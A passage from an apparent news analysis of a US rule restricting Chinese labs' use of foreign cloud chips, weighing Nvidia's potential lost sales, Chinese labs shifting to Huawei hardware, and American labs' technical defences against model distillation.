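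Nvidia could lose a large amount of sales. Before the rule, one forecast was that Chinese use of foreign clouds would grow by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, or about 790,000 B300s, by the end of 2027. That growth would be worth about $35 billion at the roughly $45,000 per chip that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary agreed to pay for GB300 hardware. Nvidia's total revenue in the year to January 2026 was about $216 billion.

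For now, Nvidia can probably sell most of those chips elsewhere, because buyers already wait months for new B300s. The critics' case depends more on what happens after the shortage ends. A Chinese lab that has rewritten its software for Huawei chips may not return to Nvidia, even if Washington later allows it to. Jensen Huang has long argued that China should keep access to Nvidia's chips. He has a financial interest in this, but his warning about losing customers permanently could still be right.

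Some critics would rather rely more on American labs' technical defences against distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has suggested that these could reduce the need for immediate government action on open models, according to Zhou. If the defences account for much of the delay to models like GLM-5.5, the United States could gain part of its longer lead without giving up any chip sales. Supporters of the rule can point out that Moonshot responded to the defences by starting to distil Google's and Meta's models instead, and that a lab has fewer alternatives when it loses access to a large cluster of Nvidia chips.
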